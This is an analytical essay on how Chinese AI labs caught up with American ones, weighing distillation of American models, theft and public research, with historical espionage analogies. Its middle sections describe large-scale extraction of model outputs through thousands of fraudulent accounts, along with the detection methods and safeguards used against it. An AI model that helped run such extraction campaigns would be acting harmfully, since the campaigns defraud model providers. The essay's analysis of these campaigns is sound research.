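In both Cocks's method and RSA, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, n. Security depends on how hard it is to recover the primes from n. An RSA user encrypts a message, written as a number M, by calculating the remainder when Mᵉ is divided by n, where e is another published number. Cocks used n in place of e, so his method is a special case of RSA.

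The academics' published work makes a leak very unlikely, although the methods and dates alone might well suggest one, since a secret agency had the answer four years before the academics did. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman had no practical example of public-key encryption to offer, although Cocks had found one three years earlier. A leaker would presumably have passed on the part that worked. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman then spent months inventing schemes and breaking them before they found one they could not break. Their scheme also allowed different values of the encryption exponent e, whereas Cocks had fixed it. Both groups did draw on a common source, number theory that had been public for centuries.

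### What did spying add to the East German economy?

The estimates of what Fuchs contributed are informed guesses about one project. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson had far better data, because some records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service survived the state's collapse. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Meyersson and Glitz, 2017) describes their dataset as covering the entire flow of information from East German informants between 1970 and 1989. They linked this flow to the gap between the two Germanys in each industry's total factor productivity (how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital). If espionage helped, the gap should have narrowed more in the industries that received more information.

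East German industrial espionage narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022). Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) estimates that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity had been half the West German level, for example, it would have been about 43% of it without espionage. An earlier version of the paper put the effect at 6.3 percentage points of the gap. That is a different measure from the one in the published version, so the two figures do not contradict each other, but the size of the effect depends on the calculation.

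This is probably the best measurement of what spying adds across an economy, but spies do not choose their targets at random. If they concentrated on industries that East Germany was already investing in, some of the gain may have come from that investment rather than from the secrets.

East Germany got most of the benefit of its industrial espionage from a few high-quality pieces of information, so a count of thefts would be a poor guide to how much they helped. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports that the benefit was also greatest in industries where the country was not too far behind. Stolen knowledge was therefore most useful to people who were already capable. By the same reasoning, a lab's skill is no evidence against copying, and proof of copying would not show that the lab lacked skill.

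### Which evidence decided the cases?

In each case two or more parties had built things that did much the same job, but the similarity did not show whether anyone had copied. The Soviet atomic bomb turned out to involve deliberate copying, public-key cryptography came from independent work, and the Chinese warheads came from a mixture of the two that could not be separated. Even Bethe, who knew more about hydrogen bombs than almost anyone, overestimated how unlikely a second discovery was.

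Fuchs's confession and the 1988 document were much better evidence because they showed that particular information had been passed. The W-88's measurements were useful because, like a misspelling shared by two students' essays, they were unlikely to have been produced twice independently. Such evidence establishes only that the information arrived, not that it was trusted or correct. Beria distrusted the excellent reports he received, and Fuchs's account of the Classical Super described a bomb that would not work.

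Historians needed dated working papers to find out whether a team had used the information it had, and the failures recorded in them were often the most revealing part. The Soviet and Chinese physicists and the inventors of RSA all spent months or years on ideas that someone with the answer would have skipped. A team could forge such a history, but it would have to invent many plausible mistakes. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent would be the logs of its abandoned training runs and records of where its training data came from.

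## What is the direct evidence that the labs shared a hidden source?

A company that distils a rival's model leaves records in its own training data and in the rival's logs, which show which accounts sent requests, what they requested and how often. None of the Chinese labs has opened its training data to investigators. Most of the direct evidence comes from the rivals' logs, and American companies have published only summaries of those.

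American officials tend to make three claims at once: that Chinese labs collected the outputs of American models on a large scale, that this improved the labs' own models, and that it explains how they got so close to the frontier. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the other two.

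### What do the US agencies allege?

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the strongest official version of the accusation in a joint advisory on distillation on 8 September. (The NSA collects signals intelligence, and CISA is the government's cybersecurity agency.) The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

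| Company | When | American models it allegedly trained on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including Claude 3.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, for V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | Eighteen entries, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus and three Gemini models, for M2 |
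| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models, for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

Claude models are on all six lists and GPT models on five, so if the labs shared a single hidden source, it was probably Claude. The companies mostly wanted help with reasoning, programming and "agentic" work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task with many steps. According to the agencies, MiniMax's staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check their own software. This help also came from an American model, but it would not appear in any training data.

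The lists look hastily compiled. Moonshot's has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for one model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly. DeepSeek's list includes models that came out after R1.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale of the campaigns shows how much the companies wanted the data, but they may have wanted it because the alternative was expensive, not because there was none. The agencies may also have secret evidence of what went on inside the labs, but outsiders cannot check it, just as they could not check the Cox Committee's findings on Chinese warheads.

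### What have the American companies reported?

Anthropic has published the most figures. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three labs of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It did not give a full breakdown of accounts by lab, but said Moonshot used hundreds. SCSP reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

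Anthropic gave newer figures on 10 September, when it announced that it had detected campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. This period overlaps with the one in the June disclosure, so adding the two counts could count some exchanges twice. ThePrint reports that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of over 800 per account. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's count had risen to more than 23 million.

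OpenAI has made similar accusations with fewer figures. Just Security quotes it telling a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Google also published a report on distillation early in the year. Toner groups it with OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts as describing activity by Chinese firms, and considers Anthropic's the most detailed. A White House memo in April accused "mostly China-based actors", as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) put it.

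To identify who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods and the information attached to each request. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched request data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers might also switch quickly, but they would not usually send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, which is the kind of pattern Anthropic describes.

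### Should we believe them?

The companies making the accusations compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also has a political interest, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China, and rapid Chinese progress looked like evidence that those limits were failing. In its February post, Anthropic attributed much of that progress to distillation and presented distillation as another reason to restrict chips.

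Still, it is hard to believe that Anthropic and OpenAI invented the campaigns. The two companies are also rivals of each other, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. A company that only wanted to look good would have preferred not to admit that Chinese labs had opened tens of thousands of false accounts with it.

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) draws on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how to distil leading models, including without permission. Reuters examined more than 80 papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the military had collected American models' outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). This shows that Chinese researchers distil leading models and sometimes write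 about it openly. It is weaker evidence about Moonshot or Alibaba, which are not military institutions.

China's government denies the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in April. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argues that the White House wants to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, aligned with American interests. That may well be true, but it would not make the accusations false.

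None of these replies addresses a particular account, date or researcher. A lab that had not distilled Anthropic's models could let an auditor compare its training data with Anthropic's logs, though it might refuse for ordinary commercial reasons. I think the main campaigns very likely took place, but the exact volumes are less certain because they depend on which exchanges count as distillation.

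### Did the extraction help?

A lab can collect many answers from a teacher model and gain little from them. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that training on some teacher models unexpectedly makes the student worse. He says that getting useful data out of a teacher is a research problem.

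Distilled answers are most useful early in post-training, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate worked examples. A lab that is new to a kind of task can gain a lot quickly at this stage. Distilled answers are much less useful in reinforcement learning, which has to strengthen or weaken what the student model itself does. If the student would never have tried the teacher model's solution, knowing that the solution worked does little to help the lab adjust the student.

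Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges in the February disclosure would total between 150 and 400 billion tokens. He thought this was enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had 20 billion. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were equally long, they would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. But they may have been much shorter, since the agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests nearer to a thousand tokens each.

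Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much and were probably the work of a small team. Some had nothing to do with ability, such as those in which DeepSeek had Claude rewrite answers to politically sensitive questions so that they would be safe under Chinese censorship. In others, Claude graded answers, and a lab can use those grades in reinforcement learning.

I am less sure that the number is negligible. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, published later in 2026, Lambert put the usual size of a fine-tuning dataset at around a million prompts. By that measure, 150,000 good examples in one narrow area would be a useful contribution. The count also covers only Claude, and the agencies accuse DeepSeek of using GPT, Gemini and Grok models too.

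Lambert adds that good prompts are often harder to get than good answers. Anthropic says in its September report that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent their own models' conversations with users to Claude and trained on its replies. Users bring the problems that a lab most wants its model to handle, so these labs already had good prompts and needed only the answers.

The labs' behaviour also suggests that they found the outputs useful. Alibaba's engineers are unlikely to have sent millions of requests a day if the results were worthless.

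Better evidence came from a Reuters report on 26 November, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the new safeguards had slowed the lab's work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead, as Constantin recounts. Two people said that Z.ai had fallen behind on GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November, and one of them partly blamed the safeguards. The sources are anonymous, but someone familiar with Moonshot has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the lab depended on its rivals.

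The effect is difficult to measure by watching how far the labs fall behind now, because another restriction arrived at almost the same time. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to sell Chinese AI firms more than a set amount of computing power. Moonshot rents computers abroad for training, and losing them all could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Constantin gives no comparable figure for the safeguards. If Kimi K4 is late, it will be hard to tell which restriction delayed it.

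### Do the labs that extracted more have better models?

If distillation were the main source of the labs' ability, we might expect the labs with the most exchanges to have the best models. We can roughly compare four of the labs using Anthropic's counts and Epoch's scores of 1 September.

| Developer | Claude exchanges, according to Anthropic | Score of latest model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 (February) | 155.2 |
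| MiniMax | over 13 million (February) | 147.8 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million (February), over 23 million (September) | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million (June), over 151 million (September) | 156.4 |

Alibaba has about a thousand times as many exchanges as DeepSeek but scores only 1.2 points higher, a difference smaller than Epoch's margin of error. MiniMax has almost ninety times as many as DeepSeek and scores about seven points lower. This seems to count against the idea that distillation is the core of these labs' development.

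But four labs are far too few for a test. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, and is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. With the February and June counts, the correlation between volume and score is 0. With the September counts for Moonshot and Alibaba, it is 0.6. If volume and score were unrelated, four labs would still show a correlation at least that high about one time in five. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's February counts must also be too low by now, since Anthropic named both labs again in September.

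The counts are also a poor measure of what a lab learned. SCSP warns that they are lower bounds from different periods, and that nobody has verified them independently. They cover only one American company's models and only the campaigns it detected, so a lab that hides its campaigns well will seem to have extracted little. A lab may learn more from a few thousand records of Claude working through hard problems than from a million requests to tidy up text. A weak lab may also distil more because it is weak, which could hide a real benefit from distillation.

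For Z.ai we have only the agencies' statement that it had taken billions of tokens by mid-2026. At Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, a billion tokens is 40,000 to 100,000 exchanges. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that in June Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model in the global top three on a major benchmark. Unless "billions" means hundreds of billions, Z.ai did this with far fewer outputs from American models than Alibaba collected.

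### What about the labs the agencies did not name?

A strong lab that had never distilled an American model would be much better evidence than any comparison of counts. The advisory leaves out ByteDance, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and Xiaomi. In April, Xiaomi's flagship model tied with Moonshot's on Artificial Analysis' index and scored two points more than DeepSeek's. So on 9 September, the day after the agencies published the advisory, someone could have cited Xiaomi as proof that a Chinese lab could do just as well without distilling.

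The next day Anthropic accused Xiaomi too, and CyberScoop also lists Xiaomi among the seven labs. The agencies may have lacked evidence against Xiaomi or had a reason to leave it out, but a lab's absence from the advisory is weak evidence that it did not distil. We also have much less reliable evidence of how close the other four companies' models are to the frontier.

The agencies say StepFun, by contrast, trained on nine American models, including some of the best available at the time. Yet it has no score on Epoch's index, and little public evidence places it near the frontier. If the accusation is true, a lab can distil from many models and still not catch up.

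### Does extraction explain how close the labs are?

To justify the word "core", the agencies would have to show that the labs would be much further behind without American outputs. The best argument for this is that the frontier keeps moving into new areas. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect similar problems, get a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune its own model on them to give it some initial ability in the subject. If it does this with every new skill the Americans develop, it can stay only a few months behind for years. A modest benefit to each lab could also make it far more likely that several succeed together, as in the earlier example with six labs.

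Lambert doubts that the effect is so large. After the initial fine-tuning, he writes in natolambert, a lab still has "A TON of work" to do before its model comes close to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. It must generate and filter more data and then run a great deal of reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning has come to account for more of a model's final performance, he thinks distillation has become less important. (He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have taught K3, but accepts that distillation is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude.)

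The strongest models are also not always the best teachers. Lambert says that teams building open models have often got better results from a smaller, unexpected teacher model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) partly fits this, since only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable, but the labs may have used the others because they were easier to access. If open-weight models are nearly as effective for distillation, a lab that lost access to Claude could replace much of what it had been taking.

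Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar argument about human teachers. American labs pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts, and Millidge suspects that its labs distil mainly because it is much cheaper and easier, which he says is also why Zyphra does it. If he is right, Chinese labs could still make progress without distilling, but it would be more expensive and take somewhat longer. He also says that Chinese labs distil one another's models.

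Millidge cites DeepSeek's paper on R1 as evidence that a lab can do without a teacher model. DeepSeek trained one version of the model to reason with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. This worked, though less efficiently and with some odd behaviour. It is probably the best experiment we have, but it doesn't fully rule out a teacher, because that version started from DeepSeek-V3, which the agencies say DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of American models. Microsoft later trained a reasoning model from scratch, but Millidge doubts that it removed every trace of other models' reasoning from its data, because the internet is now full of it.

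Neither Lambert nor Millidge has seen the Chinese labs' training records, and both train models on other models' outputs, so they may tend to see the practice as normal. But Toner, whose testimony recommends stronger protection for American companies, also told the Senate that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, are "at least as important". Some of the labs' skills could not have come from imitation. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, describes their work on quantization, which means storing a model's weights with less precision to reduce the memory and computing power it needs. Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run this way, which training it on Claude's answers would not have achieved.

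So the public evidence does not justify the word "core". It also does not justify Lambert's view that distillation was not "a crucial factor", at least for every lab. He wrote that in February, when the largest known campaign had 13 million exchanges, and Alibaba's is now more than eleven times as large.

### Is there evidence of stolen secrets or weights?

The agencies accuse the six companies of distillation. Evidence of espionage comes instead from Toner's testimony, which describes three thefts from American AI companies.

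Much of what Linwei Ding took from Google concerned TPUs, Google's own AI chips. This material might help a company design chips, but it would be less useful to one training a language model on chips it had bought or rented.

The 2023 break-in at OpenAI gave the attacker algorithmic secrets, which are closer to what a rival lab would want. Toner relies on a 2024 New York Times article whose headline mentions fears that China "could, too", so the newspaper was treating Chinese theft as a danger rather than something that had happened. Anything taken in 2023 would also have been rather old by the time the Chinese labs got near the frontier. OpenAI released its first reasoning model only in September 2024, although it may have been discussing the ideas earlier.

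Of the thefts, the one from Mercor could most easily have supplied several labs at once. Mercor provides training data to leading American AI companies, and hackers stole four terabytes from it in April 2026. Toner thinks much of this data could help train advanced models. Anyone who obtained it might get the expert solutions that American labs had paid for, without querying Claude, and could pass copies to others. But the theft happened too late to explain the models that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025.

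Toner does not connect this theft with a particular Chinese model either, but that should not reassure us much. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND found many areas in which leading AI companies could immediately improve their security. A successful thief might also leave no sign. Klaus Fuchs, for example, passed on nuclear secrets for years before anyone caught him.

Evidence that Alibaba and Moonshot ran distillation campaigns is also some evidence that they did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A lab with a stolen copy of Claude could query it in private, so it would have little need to send Anthropic 151 million requests through fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic's new safeguards would not have slowed it down. This argument does not apply to algorithmic secrets, because a lab that had stolen OpenAI's or Anthropic's training methods would still want good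 data to use them on.

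## Was enough publicly known for several labs to succeed without secrets?

Reasoning models are the best test of the ripe-knowledge explanation, because we know when the idea became public and how much its inventor revealed. OpenAI showed o1 on 12 September 2024 but did not publish its method. Just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5, each with a paper explaining how the model was trained. If public knowledge was enough, most of the steps in these papers should already have been published, and teams without access to secrets should be able to get similar results.

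### What did OpenAI give away?

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, gave competitors useful information, though it didn't explain how to reproduce the model. OpenAI wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A graph showed o1's score rising steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. On AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 12%.

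A rival now knew that a familiar technique worked, that more computing power would make it work better, and roughly how much there was to gain. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage", and this made the full reasoning much harder to collect as training data.

### How did DeepSeek and Moonshot do it?

Millidge cites the version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this version, R1-Zero, in detail. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, its own pre-trained model, which could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems. It collected questions whose answers a program can check: mathematics problems with one final answer, programming tasks with tests, and multiple-choice questions in science and logic. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

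For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with some reasoning followed by an answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the right format. The training program then compared each attempt with the rest of its group. If r is an attempt's reward, its score is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training program adjusts the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far the model can change at once. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

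DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's AIME score rose to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek had people and another of its models rewrite some of R1-Zero's solutions in a more natural style, fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of these, and then alternated between reinforcement learning and more fine-tuning. The score on an instruction-following test rose from 46.6 for R1-Zero to 83.3 for R1. The AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, so reinforcement learning alone had produced nearly all of the gain in competition mathematics.

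Moonshot used much the same method, described in *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025). It also gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like DeepSeek, it did without two more elaborate techniques: searching through a tree of possible reasoning steps and training a second network to judge how promising an unfinished solution is. Its model scored 77.5% on AIME.

The main difference is that Moonshot first fine-tuned its model on a small set of long worked solutions, a "warm-up" that R1-Zero's training did not include. This step is an obvious place where another model's outputs could enter the training data. Moonshot also used a different formula for adjusting the weights, from a family called mirror descent, and trained k1.5 on images as well as text.

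### How much of the recipe was already in print?

Nearly all the necessary methods were publicly known. Researchers had published the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO in 2017, and by 2022 OpenAI had described how to use it on language models. Papers on getting models to reason step by step also date from 2022. DeepSeek had published its own group comparison method, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1. Labs still had to apply these methods at scale to a strong model, with simple rewards, and keep training for thousands of steps.

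DeepSeek also compared GRPO with the older PPO on mathematics problems, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with one of its settings at the usual default of 0.95, but nearly as well with it set to 1. A team could therefore have nearly matched GRPO's results with an algorithm that had been public for more than seven years. But papers often leave out this kind of detail, and a team that kept the default might have concluded that the whole approach was poor.

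The paper also describes approaches that DeepSeek abandoned, including tree search and a model that grades each step of the reasoning. In the hydrogen bomb cases, failures like these were some of the best evidence that a team did not have the answer. They are weaker evidence here because DeepSeek chose what to publish and nobody outside the company has seen its logs.

The harder problem is the model that DeepSeek started from. *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies adding such answers deliberately at this stage. Even if the US agencies' accusation about V3 is false, V3-Base had probably been trained on some of OpenAI's answers before the reinforcement learning began.

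Four months was fast by earlier standards. After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, similar models with open weights took more than two years to appear, according to *Publication decisions for large language models*, even though OpenAI had published a long paper about it. The difficulty then was paying for and engineering a very large training run. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* credits free software for training large models with speeding up the later attempts. By late 2024 several Chinese companies had strong pre-trained models of their own, so the step to reasoning was comparatively small and cheap for them, even without a published method.

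### A second pair of papers

On 18 February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot again published on the same subject (TMTPost, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Unveil New Attention Mechanisms*, 2025). Attention is the step in which a model works out, for each token, how relevant every earlier token is. Doubling the length of a text requires about four times as many comparisons. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that attention accounts for 70% to 80% of the delay when a model writes with 64,000 tokens of context.

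Both labs divide the text into blocks, estimate with little computation which blocks matter for the current token, and have the model read only those in full. Moonshot's version is simpler. In the main experiments in *MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), each block has 512 tokens. MoBA averages the lists of numbers that represent the tokens in each block, compares the averages with the current token, and picks three blocks, always including the one that contains the current token. For each token in a text of 32,768 tokens, the model therefore reads at most 1,536, or less than 5%.

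DeepSeek's version, NSA, uses a small trained network to summarise each block instead of taking an average. The model attends to the summaries, the most relevant blocks and the most recent tokens, and learns how much weight to give each of the three. MoBA adds no new parameters, so a lab can switch an existing model between full attention and MoBA.

The two papers start from the same gap in earlier research, which anyone following the field could have noticed. Both cite Quest and MInference, 2024 methods that skip parts of the text when people use a finished model, and both criticize such methods for doing little to reduce the computing needed for training.

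Distillation is a poor explanation for this pair, because a model's answers do not reveal how its attention works. A lab could train on a billion of Claude's replies without learning which blocks of text Claude had skipped, if any. Someone could have stolen such a design, but there is no public evidence of that.

### Are these pairs multiples in Merton's sense?

R1 and k1.5 are better described as two reconstructions of one result OpenAI had announced, o1, than as discoveries independent of OpenAI. Both papers refer to o1, and both labs knew, as the later builders of hydrogen bombs did, that it could be done. R1 and k1.5 may still have been independent of each other. BestHub's *How DeepSeek and Kimi's Open-Source Collaboration Is Redefining China's AI Landscape* puts the two releases only two hours apart, and Moonshot could hardly have written its 25-page report in that time, let alone trained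 the model. But engineers from the two companies could have talked in the months before, and we couldn't tell from either paper whether they had.

The attention papers are closer to a true multiple, since no company had announced a product for the two labs to imitate. Moonshot was already using MoBA to answer Kimi users' requests when it published, and DeepSeek had trained a model of 27 billion weights on 260 billion tokens to test NSA, so neither can have copied the other's paper. The designs differ in detail but share the same central message, so the pair would probably meet the economist Don Patinkin's strict rule for what counts as one discovery.

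The matching dates are less remarkable than they look. A lab with a finished paper has good reason to release it as soon as it hears that a rival is about to publish. Some matches would also happen by chance, because both labs publish often. If two labs each release ten notable items a year on random working days, we should expect 10 × 10 ÷ 250 = 0.4 same-day pairs a year, and at least one pair in about a third of years. Two pairs within a month, each on a single topic, would still be a surprising coincidence, so rivalry is the more likely explanation.

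### Has anyone repeated the work in the open?

DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods but not their training data, so a sceptic can suspect that their models also depended on something undisclosed. Projects that publish everything can partly answer this suspicion. The best documented is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the model's weights, data, code, training logs and intermediate versions.

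The table compares Olmo with the models it was trying to catch and with the LLM360 project's K2-V2, which is also fully open. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The developers ran their own tests, so small differences mean little.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI, September 2024) | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba, 2025) | 80.8 | 67.3 |
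| OLMo 2 32B (Ai2, before reasoning training) | 4.6 | 36.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (Ai2, December 2025) | 80.6 | 57.5 |
| K2-V2 70B (LLM360) | 78.4 | 64.0 |

About fifteen months after o1, a non-profit's model had equalled it in competition mathematics with a method that anyone can inspect. The AIME 2024 problems had been online for nearly two years by then, but the model also got 78.1% on the 2025 problems. It remained about 20 points behind o1 on the science questions, perhaps because a model with 32 billion weights can store fewer facts than a larger one.

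The first version of Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The extra reinforcement learning that turned it into version 3.1 took another 21 days on 224 chips, or about $226,000 at the same price. These figures leave out salaries and most of the experiments, which Ai2 ran on smaller models. Alibaba or Moonshot could afford even several times that amount.

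But Olmo's training used other models. Its fine-tuning data include synthetic examples of long reasoning, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the process included distillation. Ai2 also trained some versions by reinforcement learning straight from the pre-trained model, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. Those versions would be a better test, but Ai2 had deliberately put worked reasoning into the later part of pre-training.

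Many other teams took a shorter route. *DeepScaleR*, one of several similar projects cited in *RLVE* (2025), claims in its title to surpass OpenAI's o1-preview with a model of only 1.5 billion weights. The project started from a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

That kind of training is very effective. In Ai2's tests, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B solved 15.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, while a model of the same family and size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs solved 70.3%. Since January 2025, any company has been able to download R1 and openly use its outputs to train a model to reason, so it didn't need to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms to get started.

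The open projects therefore support the ripe-knowledge explanation for the step from ordinary models to reasoning models. They are much weaker evidence about 2026, because Kimi K3 scores almost 15 points above o1 on Epoch's index, roughly a year's progress at the frontier, and neither Olmo 3 nor K2-V2 comes close to that score.

### Can a lab with fewer chips keep up?

Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It considers three ways such labs might make up for this: inventing better methods than the leaders, reproducing the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs.

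The first is doubtful. Chinese labs have invented methods such as GRPO, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to look for more efficient ones. But a lab needs computing power to find out which ideas work at scale, and the richest American labs can also pay for many of the best researchers.

Labs do reproduce the leaders' methods. Epoch cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team nearly matched within seven months with little public information. R1 is a similar case, and Epoch roughly estimates that it took about a tenth of the computation that o1 did. But a lab that learns a new method still has to train a new model, and the leaders keep improving theirs in the meantime. Epoch also found that MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on experiments than on their final training runs. A lab that could simply copy the leaders' findings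 would need fewer experiments, so this is some evidence that the two labs do a good deal of their own research.

Epoch thinks that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps most, and guesses that it makes a lab's computing power go several times further. Much of its evidence, however, comes from lawful cases, such as R1's effect on Qwen models and OpenAI's small versions of its own models. This is good evidence that distillation is powerful, but it does not show that the Chinese labs needed to distil American models in particular. American models would still be more useful to distil wherever the open models were weaker.

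We can roughly estimate how far behind these labs should be without any such help. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Suppose a lab benefits fully from this progress, starts with a tenth of the leader's computing power, and quadruples its own every year. The tenfold gap then shrinks by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12 a year, and the lab reaches the leader's present level after about 11 months.

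In September Z.ai was seven months behind on Epoch's index and MiniMax nearly ten, although together they had less than a tenth of Anthropic's computing budget. Both did somewhat better than this estimate, but not by years. Distillation or good engineering could explain the difference. The estimate could also be wrong, because Anthropic's budget pays for serving many more customers, so the gap in spending on training is smaller than the gap in total spending.

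Epoch concluded in April that labs with a tenth of the computing power probably could not fully make up the difference, and that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. By December, Moonshot was only about three months behind on the Artificial Analysis scale that Raschka used. Between April and December, however, Anthropic's count of Moonshot's and Alibaba's exchanges with Claude also rose sharply, so the narrower gap does not favour either explanation.

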